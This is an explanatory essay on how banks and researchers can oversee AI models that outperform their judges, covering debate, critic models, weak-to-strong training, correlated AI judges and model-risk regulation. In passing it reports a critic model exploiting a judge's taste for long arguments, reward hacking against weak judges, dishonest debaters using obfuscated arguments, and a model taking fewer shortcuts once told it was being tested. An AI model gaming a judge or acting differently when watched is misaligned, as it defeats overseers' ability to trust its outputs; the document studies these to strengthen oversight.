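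In mathematics, understanding can also come after the proof. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson says that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, then studied the proof with several leading experts, including Subhash Khot, and with OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson thinks Moshkovitz probably now understands it as well as anyone, and in the autumn of 2026 Moshkovitz began giving talks to explain it. The delay put nothing at risk, because the theorem was true whether or not anyone had followed the proof. A loan committee that approves a memo before anyone has understood it has no similar assurance that the memo's conclusion is correct.

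## Can scalable oversight restore the judging of outputs?

The loan committee could get some of that assurance by asking a second AI model to check the first one's memo. But the committee would then have to judge the second model's comments, which may be just as far beyond its expertise. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. The aim is to let a judge score work that she could not have produced. That would fix a serious weakness in outcome monitoring, because unaided people often approve convincing wrong answers.

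### Testing a judge with sandwiching

A judge who can't tell good answers from bad also can't tell whether an oversight method has improved her judgment. Bowman and colleagues got around this with an experimental design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to do the task well with the model's help but without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. The non-experts are in much the same position as the validator of a model that knows more than she does, except that experts can catch their mistakes.

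In the first experiment, people chatted with one of Anthropic's early language models while they answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others were about a story of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
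| Model alone (best method) | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

With the model's help, people closed somewhat more than half the gap between their own scores and the experts'. They did so partly by cross-examining the model. For instance, they asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation, so that the model could not simply stay consistent with its earlier answers. A validator could question a model this way without knowing the subject.

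But participants sometimes accepted confident false claims they could not check. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. The experiment was also easier than real oversight, because participants learned the correct answer after every question and could see which of their tactics worked. The results come from only eight people, after the researchers excluded two who had outscored the model without its help. Bowman and colleagues did not think the method was ready for high-stakes use.

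### Critics that look for faults

Developers can train a second model to find faults in the first one's work, rather than leave people to question the first model unaided. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to do this. It reads a question and an answer and writes comments on specific passages.

Training a critic requires someone to grade its critiques, and a grader who doesn't know what is wrong with an answer can't easily tell a real fault from an imaginary one. The researchers therefore paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing which bugs a good critique should find.

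The trained critic caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers did, even though the programmers spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. On ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The researchers think the programmers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they did not know some of the specialised software libraries involved. One would hope a critic could make up for this lack of specialist knowledge.

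McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who read its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24 per cent of cases. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates how much the critic helps, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and a persuasive but mistaken critique could also have lowered a rating.

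CriticGPT invented some bugs, and its longer critiques contained more false bugs as well as more real ones. Programmers who worked with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, since they could discard comments that made no sense to them. A programmer can often check whether a reported bug is real by running the code, but if a critique says that the memo misclassified a lease, a bank's reviewer has to look up the accounting rule and understand it.

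A more recent paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), suggests when a critic will help. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the same judge also evaluated solutions after hearing only from the model that had written them, which is called consultancy.

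The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models tested, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Because these problems occurred together and only five pairs were tested, it is unclear which mattered more. Before relying on a critic, a bank could test for both problems using cases where it already knows the answer.

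Elasky and colleagues also found that letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing measurable, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weak models helped stronger models improve their answers, though poor critiques reduced the gain. This helps developers, but a validator still has to decide whether the improved answer is right.

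### Why should the honest side win a debate?

If critiques can be wrong, a judge may need a critique of the critique, and then a critique of that. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this sequence into a game:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information.
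4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training on many such games makes both systems better at winning.

The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues compare the method to a game of Go between two experts. A beginner can't judge the individual moves, but she can count the final score to see who won.

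A debate can be short because the judge follows only one line of argument. Suppose a model reports that a bank's 1,024 loans to retailers add up to $3 billion, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The opponent asks for separate totals for the first 512 loans and the last 512. If the overall total is wrong, either those two figures don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one and asks the model to split it again. After ten splits, the two sides disagree about a single loan, which the judge can look up. A million loans would take 20 splits. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure for a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit.

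The researchers also state the general result in computer science terms. A judge who can only make quick checks, and who sees one proposed answer, can verify answers to problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are short enough to check. If she watches a debate between two perfect players, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and includes problems that might take an astronomical number of steps to solve directly. The researchers call this an analogy, since real models are not perfect players and people are not reliable algorithms.

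### Errors that nobody can locate

The debate about loans works because the opponent can find out which half contains the mistake. Sometimes that is impossible. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but neither can find them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that each range contains no actual factor. The honest debater can tell the judge that at least one of these assertions is false, but she would have to find a factor to say which.

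This is the problem of obfuscated arguments. The judge can't solve it by distrusting every argument whose critic says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say that about a long, sound argument. Spot checks don't help much either. If one step in a hundred is wrong, a random check has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen naturally in experiments where people debated physics problems.

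Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a way to stop the dishonest side from winning like this. One debater, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues in the same way within that part, until a human judge settles the last and smallest claim. The prover receives a larger reward the further off the estimator was, provided the prover named the right direction.

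Suppose one of the ten ranges in the example contains a factor and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each assertion a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover can do no better than pick a range at random, and will usually pick one that is empty, where the estimator is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. So the prover gains almost nothing from an error that it can't locate itself.

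The guarantee has several conditions. The main one is stability, which means that small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a small ρ means a stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of all studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed before the claim became false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is 4 in this case, however many studies there are. By contrast, if an argument has 20 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 20, and in the worst case a 5 per cent doubt about each step is enough to overturn the conclusion.

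An honest prover must also be able to answer every question its argument raises, and the estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. The bound on this extra power grows about eightfold with each part added to a round, so the prover can break a claim into only a few parts at a time.

The protocol is designed to reject unstable arguments. This stops a dishonest prover from winning with one, but an honest prover can also lose with a correct argument. A validator may prefer that mistake to accepting a dishonest argument, but it could be common, because many credit arguments are chains in which every link matters, such as the claim that the leases count as debt, that the company can't cancel them, and that its earnings won't cover them. The result is also mathematical, and it assumes that the human judge gets the last small claim right. An early version of the main theorem was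 wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

### Debates with human and AI judges

In practice, debate seems to help people, but not enough for a validator to rely on it. The most relevant test is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as "mirror life". Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange between AI systems, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief.

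After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one of the statements, the share showed no real change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but the judges still chose the false statement about four times in ten, and guessing would have been wrong only five times in ten. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3 per cent.

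These figures are much lower than those of Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, whose human judges were right 88 per cent of the time. Those judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they were not allowed to read. The debaters could read them and quote from them, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine. These are the percentages of correct answers:

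| | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Making advisers more persuasive made judges less accurate, but making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. This is encouraging because it suggests that the truth was easier to argue for persuasively than a falsehood.

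However, the judges in this experiment lacked information, not expertise. Anyone who can read English can understand a quotation from a story once someone points it out. The reviewer of the memo-writing model, by contrast, already has the company's accounts but may not know how to interpret them.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine. Compared with judges answering alone, a more demanding baseline, they did clearly better only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and judges allowed to read the article did better still. On the other tasks, debate gave a small advantage or none.

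In some trials the researchers let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. A single adviser was as likely to persuade judges when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. With a debate, judges were slightly worse at accepting right choices but much better at spotting wrong ones. A bank that now reads only the memo-writing model's defence of its memos could therefore benefit from also reading arguments against them.

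People can't read a debate about every output of a widely used model, so AI would have to judge most of the debates. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent after a debate, though the fall could be due to chance. Human judges also have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that people judged more accurately when they relied on physical evidence, but that no kind of reasoning protected them from the biases tested.

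### Using debate in training

Most of these experiments used debate to judge finished answers, although Irving and colleagues designed it to train models. A model trained this way may learn to please the judge without getting better at the task, as it may when trained on human ratings. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows that an opponent can reduce this risk.

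The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its solution correct. The judge never saw the right answers, which the researchers used only for measurement. In the version without critiques, the judge approved more and more solutions, while accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. In the other version, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read a critique before deciding. The judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones stayed steady for much longer there.

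Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without it and training on the right answers. That is only two percentage points, and the researchers put more weight on how the improvement lasted. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

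The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. They could diagnose the problem because they had the right answers. A validator without those answers would have seen the critic win nearly every argument, and might have concluded that the solutions were bad.

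### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Critique and debate are meant to improve the judge's verdicts. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation tests whether a stronger model can learn a task from verdicts that contain errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced the idea. A weak model, which stands in for a human supervisor, labels a set of examples, and a strong model, the student, trains on those labels. The hope is that the student already has most of the knowledge it needs and will use the labels only to identify the task.

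Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the trained student scores 78 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, PGR is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor's verdicts would also score 60 per cent, for a PGR of 0.

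Whether the student surpasses its supervisor depends on the kind of errors in the labels. Suppose a junior analyst labels 10,000 memos as sound or unsound and gets 1,000 wrong through carelessness. Nothing in those memos predicts the mistakes, so the easiest pattern for the student to learn is the correct one. If the analyst instead mislabels 1,000 memos because he never counts leases as debt, his errors follow a rule. Training rewards the student for learning that rule, and a capable student will learn it easily, even if it could otherwise judge leases correctly.

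*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions mathematically. The supervisor's quality limits the student's, and too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's mistakes. The paper also proves that, for one class of problems and under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The student's disagreements with its supervisor can therefore be a sign of success, but a validator who knows only what the supervisor knows will see each one as an error.

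The validator can't use PGR to resolve this, because calculating it requires correct labels to train the ceiling model and correct answers to score the student. If she had those, she wouldn't need a weak supervisor. Researchers can measure PGR on tasks that people already know how to mark, but the validator then has to assume that the result carries over to tasks nobody can mark.

### When the gap widens

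Oversight that works with a slightly stronger model may fail with a much stronger one. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measures the strength of each with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In chess, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

so a player who is 400 points behind can expect about one point from every 11 games. In oversight the rate also depends on the task, since extra general ability helps more in some contests than in others.

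Engels considers a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Shorter steps are each more likely to succeed, but the chain then needs more of them, and any one can fail. If four steps each had an independent 85 per cent chance of success, the chain would succeed 52 per cent of the time. Even with a well-chosen number of steps, the estimated chance of success across a gap of 400 points was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent for finding backdoors in code and 9.4 per cent for a wargame. The rates were lower still when the systems under oversight were stronger.

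These numbers come from simplified games and fitted curves, so they are weak evidence of the rate at any particular bank or laboratory. Encouragingly, Kenton and colleagues also found in their 2024 experiments that judges became somewhat more accurate as debaters got stronger. But stronger debaters help only if the judge can still tell who is winning, and Engels's estimates suggest that a debate between systems far above the judge's level would often end with the wrong verdict.

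### Judges that make the same mistakes

A bank that can't trust one AI judge might use ten and go with the majority. For this to work well, the judges have to make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often they make the same ones, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten AI judges. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of such a correlation on a vote. It implies that K judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as

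K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which is also Hossain and colleagues' figure. Hiring more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 4.8, however many there are.

Other experiments confirm that panels add little. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 per cent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge beat the panel, because weaker judges that shared the same errors outvoted the best one. However, a bank has to know which judge is best before it can rely on that judge alone.

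Better models seem to have more mistakes in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues state the consequence in their title, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, so two models do not count as alike merely because both are usually right. Hossain and colleagues found the strongest dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. Even a different type of AI judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge and found that the two kinds tended to be wrong about the same cases.

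This gives a precise form to the warning in SR 11-7 against taking too much comfort from agreement with a benchmark. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on a memo and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of cases. With a correlation of 0.21, the figure is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.9 per cent

When the two agree, the chance that both are wrong is then about 3.4 per cent, but a validator who assumed they were independent would put it at 1.2 per cent. She could measure the correlation on cases with known answers, but it may be higher on the hardest cases, which have no known answers.

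Shared errors are a problem for debate and critique as well. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic was a copy of the model it criticised. It still caught many errors, probably because checking a solution is a different task from finding one, but it can't be expected to catch a false claim that both copies treat as true.

### Which methods also check the reasoning?

When an outcome is missing, a panel of AI judges provides a substitute by scoring each memo. The validator can track these scores over time as she would track defaults, but they give her no reason to think that any particular argument is sound. Weak-to-strong generalisation offers at most a better source of scores, because the student model learns only which answers to give. Both methods can partly restore outcome monitoring, but neither helps with design review.

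Critique and debate can do more, since a critic has to say what is wrong and where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large change to a company's software. One model claims that a function returns the wrong value, the other defends it by tracing the calculation, and they eventually disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. A debate about the memo might similarly end in a disagreement about whether the company can cancel one lease, which the reviewer can check in the contract.

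Even so, like any check of written reasoning, this reviews one argument and not the model that wrote it. Also, not all debates examine reasoning. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge decided only whether the final answer was right.

There is little experience with scalable oversight protocols outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production, and no published work on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

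Debate also needs the argument to end in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. Many disputes about a credit memo could be settled by a lease or a line in the accounts, but others would depend on next year's sales, which even an honest opponent couldn't show the judge before the bank has to decide.

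## Must a model be understood before it is relied on?

A bank can't stop lending until someone finds a way to check forecasts of next year's sales, so it has to decide whether to rely on the memo-writing model without understanding it. Economists, statisticians and doctors argued about similar choices long before language models existed, and bank supervisors and AI developers have since had to adopt working answers.

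### Judging a model by its predictions

The best-known case for relying on outcomes is *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay by the economist Milton Friedman (1953). The argument has four steps:

1. The purpose of a theory is to predict things that nobody has observed yet.
2. Every useful theory simplifies, so its assumptions are always false to some degree.
3. The only way to find out whether they are close enough to the truth is to see whether the predictions come true.
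4. Critics who reject a theory because its assumptions are unrealistic are therefore applying the wrong test.

In one of Friedman's examples, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that he solves the equations of motion before each one, even though he doesn't. By the same reasoning, a validator who objects to a model's design hasn't found a fault in the model as long as its forecasts keep coming true.

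The philosopher Daniel Hausman attacked the third step in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992). A used-car buyer may care only about how well the car runs, but she can learn about that from an inspection as well as a test drive. If a mechanic looks under the bonnet and finds a worn belt, she learns something about how the car will run next month that she could not have learned by driving it today. Hausman accepts that predictions are what matter, but denies that past predictions are the only evidence about future ones.

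Friedman's essay leaves some room for requiring that a model be understood. It says a theory should come with a statement of when it works, because the formula for a falling body is accurate for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. That statement would be hard to write using only records of dropped balls.

The statistician Leo Breiman made a similar case for machine learning in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians assumed a formula for how nature had produced their data, then fitted it and drew conclusions from the result. If the formula describes nature badly, those conclusions apply only to the formula. Breiman preferred to treat nature's mechanism as unknown and choose the algorithm that best predicted data not used to train it.

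Breiman also described a difficulty with this, the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and several of the resulting models will often predict about equally well while differing in which variables matter. This problem is now also called underspecification. In a published reply, the statistician David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in their data. Breiman's test on held-back data can't show which of the equally good models will predict well in those conditions.

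### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine seems to support Friedman and Breiman. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists still don't fully understand why lithium steadies patients' moods. London argues that where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful tests of an AI system's accuracy should count for more than whether people can explain how it works.

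Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s they gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are a warning sign after an attack. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with dummy pills. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on dummy pills. A reviewer who judged the treatment by its design would probably have approved it.

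Doctors trust drug trials for reasons that only partly carry over to AI models. When researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody thought of. Someone validating a credit model usually has repayment records only for the applicants the bank chose to approve.

A bank could test a model without understanding it. It would show the loan committee the model's memo for a random half of applications, then compare default rates between the two halves. If the memos cut the default rate from 3 to 2 per cent, the bank would need about 3,800 loans in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A bank could easily reach that number with credit cards, but few banks make that many large corporate loans.

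Language models also differ from drugs in that they may notice a test and change their behavior. Fable 5.2 appeared to do this when it took far fewer shortcuts after being told that it was in a benchmark. Patients in a drug trial can respond to being tested too, so researchers don't tell them which pill they are taking. The closest equivalent for a language model is to suppress its awareness of the test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model, which London's argument was meant to show is unnecessary.

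Finally, next year's tablets will contain the same compound and be taken by people with much the same kind of body, whereas a vendor can replace a model's weights overnight, and borrowers' economic conditions may change almost as fast.

### Relations that break when people act on them

Relying on a model can change the relationships it describes, as the economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). In statistical models from the 1960s, higher inflation went with lower unemployment, and some economists advised governments to accept more inflation in return for more jobs. Lucas argued that such relationships depend on what people expect. Once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together.

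Friedman had predicted this breakdown in a December 1967 lecture by reasoning about how people form expectations. This was consistent with the 1953 essay, because the expectations theory later made the better predictions. But in 1967, anyone deciding between the two theories had to choose before most of those predictions could come true.

Banks can cause the same kind of break. Suppose 10,000 customers make their first six payments on time and 100 of them later default, a rate of 1 per cent. The bank then starts raising the credit limit of everyone who makes six payments on time. This attracts 300 people who make the six payments, borrow up to the new limit and disappear. The default rate is now 400 out of 10,300, or 3.9 per cent. A fraud investigator could have predicted this, but the old records contained no sign of it. Similarly, companies could learn what content in their annual reports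 leads the memo-writing model to write favourable memos, and include more of it.

Being able to read a model isn't enough, though. Economists could read every equation in the models that Lucas criticised, and most of the equations had some theory behind them, but the models didn't account for people changing their behaviour when policy changed.

When the Basel Committee first proposed letting banks calculate their capital with their own credit models, in 2001, it warned that a "black box" that is "not well understood by bank personnel" gives no confidence in a bank's ratings or its estimates of default, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recount. Its later Basel III rules stopped banks from using the most advanced of these methods for some kinds of risk.

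Understanding a model also matters for reasons unrelated to accuracy. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made only by a machine, and under Singapore's principles, financial firms should let customers appeal. A customer can't easily contest a refusal if nobody can say what it was based on, even if the model is right about most other people.

### Choosing a model that people can read

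The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this choice between accuracy and understanding is often unnecessary. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Rudin also argues that readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or income.

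American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Rudin describes a set of rules that was about as accurate. The rules predict another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

Rudin supports the general claim with Breiman's Rashomon effect. If many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple enough to read. Breiman used the same effect to show how little a readable model might reveal about nature. Both can be right, because users can see how a readable model makes decisions even if they can't learn from it how the world works. A validator needs to understand both the model's decisions and the world it is applied to.

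Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for an important decision when a readable one performs as well, or at least that anyone who uses an opaque model should report how accurate the best readable one is. Banks could follow the weaker rule with little extra work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly suggest asking developers to justify a complex model by showing how much it outperforms simpler ones across quite different inputs. They also cite a Canadian report expressing doubt that complex models are always more accurate.

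Rudin's case is weaker for the memo-writing model, because no readable model can write several pages about a company's debt. The bank could still let a scorecard make the recommendation and use the language model only to summarise the accounts. Guidance for insurers quoted by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describes another arrangement, in which complex AI is used only to challenge and refine traditional models. The firm then relies on a model that its staff can read and uses the opaque model as a benchmark.

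### Repairing a model instead of understanding it

Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC as Acting Comptroller from May 2021 to February 2025, argues that banks have misunderstood why they need interpretability. Staff trust a conventional model because they can find and fix the faulty part when it fails. Nobody can yet repair a language model by reading its internals. Hsu therefore says in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* that regulators should ask only that banks be able to see enough of a system to find out why it failed and fix it. A column in the trade publication Risk.net, *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, makes the same argument and credits it to a "former chief regulator". This is presumably Hsu, since the outlet's news article *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* names him as calling for this change.

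Hsu's main example is a check for money laundering. The bank gives a model ten prompts that its compliance staff wrote in advance, instead of asking it whether a transaction is suspicious. In separate steps, the model summarizes the transaction, marks each warning sign true or false, and identifies any missing information about the customer. In later steps, it writes an account, checks that account, and recommends whether to report the transaction. If the recommendation is wrong, staff can find the step where the mistake occurred and rewrite its prompt.

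This would make many errors easier to fix. But staff can only fix errors they notice, and if a launderer's transaction passes all ten steps, the bank may never find out. Staff also need to know enough to recognise which step went wrong. Hsu acknowledges other limits, including written reasoning that doesn't reflect the model's actual computation and malicious instructions hidden in the documents it reads.

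In *AI and Category Errors* (Systemic Risk Centre, London School of Economics, 2025), Hsu warns against forcing AI into rules designed for models, software or outside services, and recommends focusing on outcomes rather than processes. One historical example in the paper is AAA credit ratings. Before 2008, investors treated AAA-rated bundles of risky mortgages as if they were as safe as AAA-rated corporate bonds. For Hsu, this shows the danger of putting unlike things in one category. It also shows the danger of relying on a track record, because the good record of AAA ratings came mostly from other products. Investors who looked at the mortgages inside the bundles had a better chance of seeing the difference.

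Hsu and interpretability researchers disagree less than the slogans suggest. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) share the worry that much of their field's work has had little practical effect. They want to judge interpretability by what people can do with its results. By that standard, suppressing a model's awareness of a test is useful because it changes what evaluators believe about the test, even though nobody fully understands how the model works.

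### How much could a wrong model cost?

Refusing to use a better model also has a cost, and Hsu and London both stress it. Suppose that the memo-writing model earns the bank an extra $10 million a year, but there is a chance q each year of a failure that costs $500 million. The bank gains on average if

q × 500 < 10

so q has to be below 2 per cent. To rule out a higher chance with 95 per cent confidence, the bank would need about 150 years without a failure, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

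The bank can't gather enough years of results in time to settle the question, so it could either try to understand the model well enough to show that the failure won't happen, or limit the damage. If it capped the loss at $50 million, q would only have to be below 20 per cent, and 14 years without a failure would be enough to show that. Supervisors have mostly chosen to limit the damage.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose waivers of this kind. A bank could use a complex model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models, the shortfall is limited, and the use is not too risky. In return, the bank would frequently test whether the model's outputs stay consistent, sometimes with outside testers, and add human oversight and tighter control of data. Circuit breakers would stop the model automatically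 in extreme or unexpected conditions. For the most important uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a serious flaw.

A circuit breaker works only if some measure changes when a model goes wrong. Losses serve this purpose for a trading model, but a bad credit memo looks much like a good one. Stopping a model quickly also requires an older model or a team of analysts that can take over, and the bank may no longer have either after relying on the model for several years.

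Models that determine how much capital a bank holds would get stricter treatment. Supervisors could allow them only for certain kinds of risk, or apply a tougher output floor. The Basel III floor stops a bank that uses its own models from reporting total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard formulas give. Suppose the standard formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion. The bank must use $72.5 billion. If the standard figure later proves right, the floor will have reduced the error from $40 billion to $27.5 billion. A 90 per cent floor would have reduced it to $10 billion.

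The floor depends less on expertise than the other safeguards do, because it limits the damage even if no one at the bank or its supervisor ever finds out what is wrong with the model. But it works only where there is a simpler calculation that people trust, and it gives up part of the benefit when the complex model is right. There is no standard formula for what a credit memo should say, for example, though a bank could limit how much it lends based on a memo.

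The waivers would probably not cover a language model in an important role, because the shortfall would be too large. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that banks may have to limit such models to low-risk activities.

### Rating a model by its consequences

The OCC's framework for examiners similarly says that banks' controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow. The OCC issued it on 4 November 2026 for what it now calls super intelligence, its term for everything it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework groups 16 subjects, from privacy to testing, under six headings.

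Examiners may rate a system by those consequences, by how much authority the bank has handed over, and by how closely people supervise it. The OCC explicitly prefers these criteria to technical sophistication. It says, for example, that a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

This reduces a problem that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found in older guidance, which required the most explanation for the models that were hardest to explain. It also suits validators with less expertise than the model, because they can often judge what a system could damage without knowing how it works. For example, a validator can list the accounts that an agent can pay from and remove some of them.

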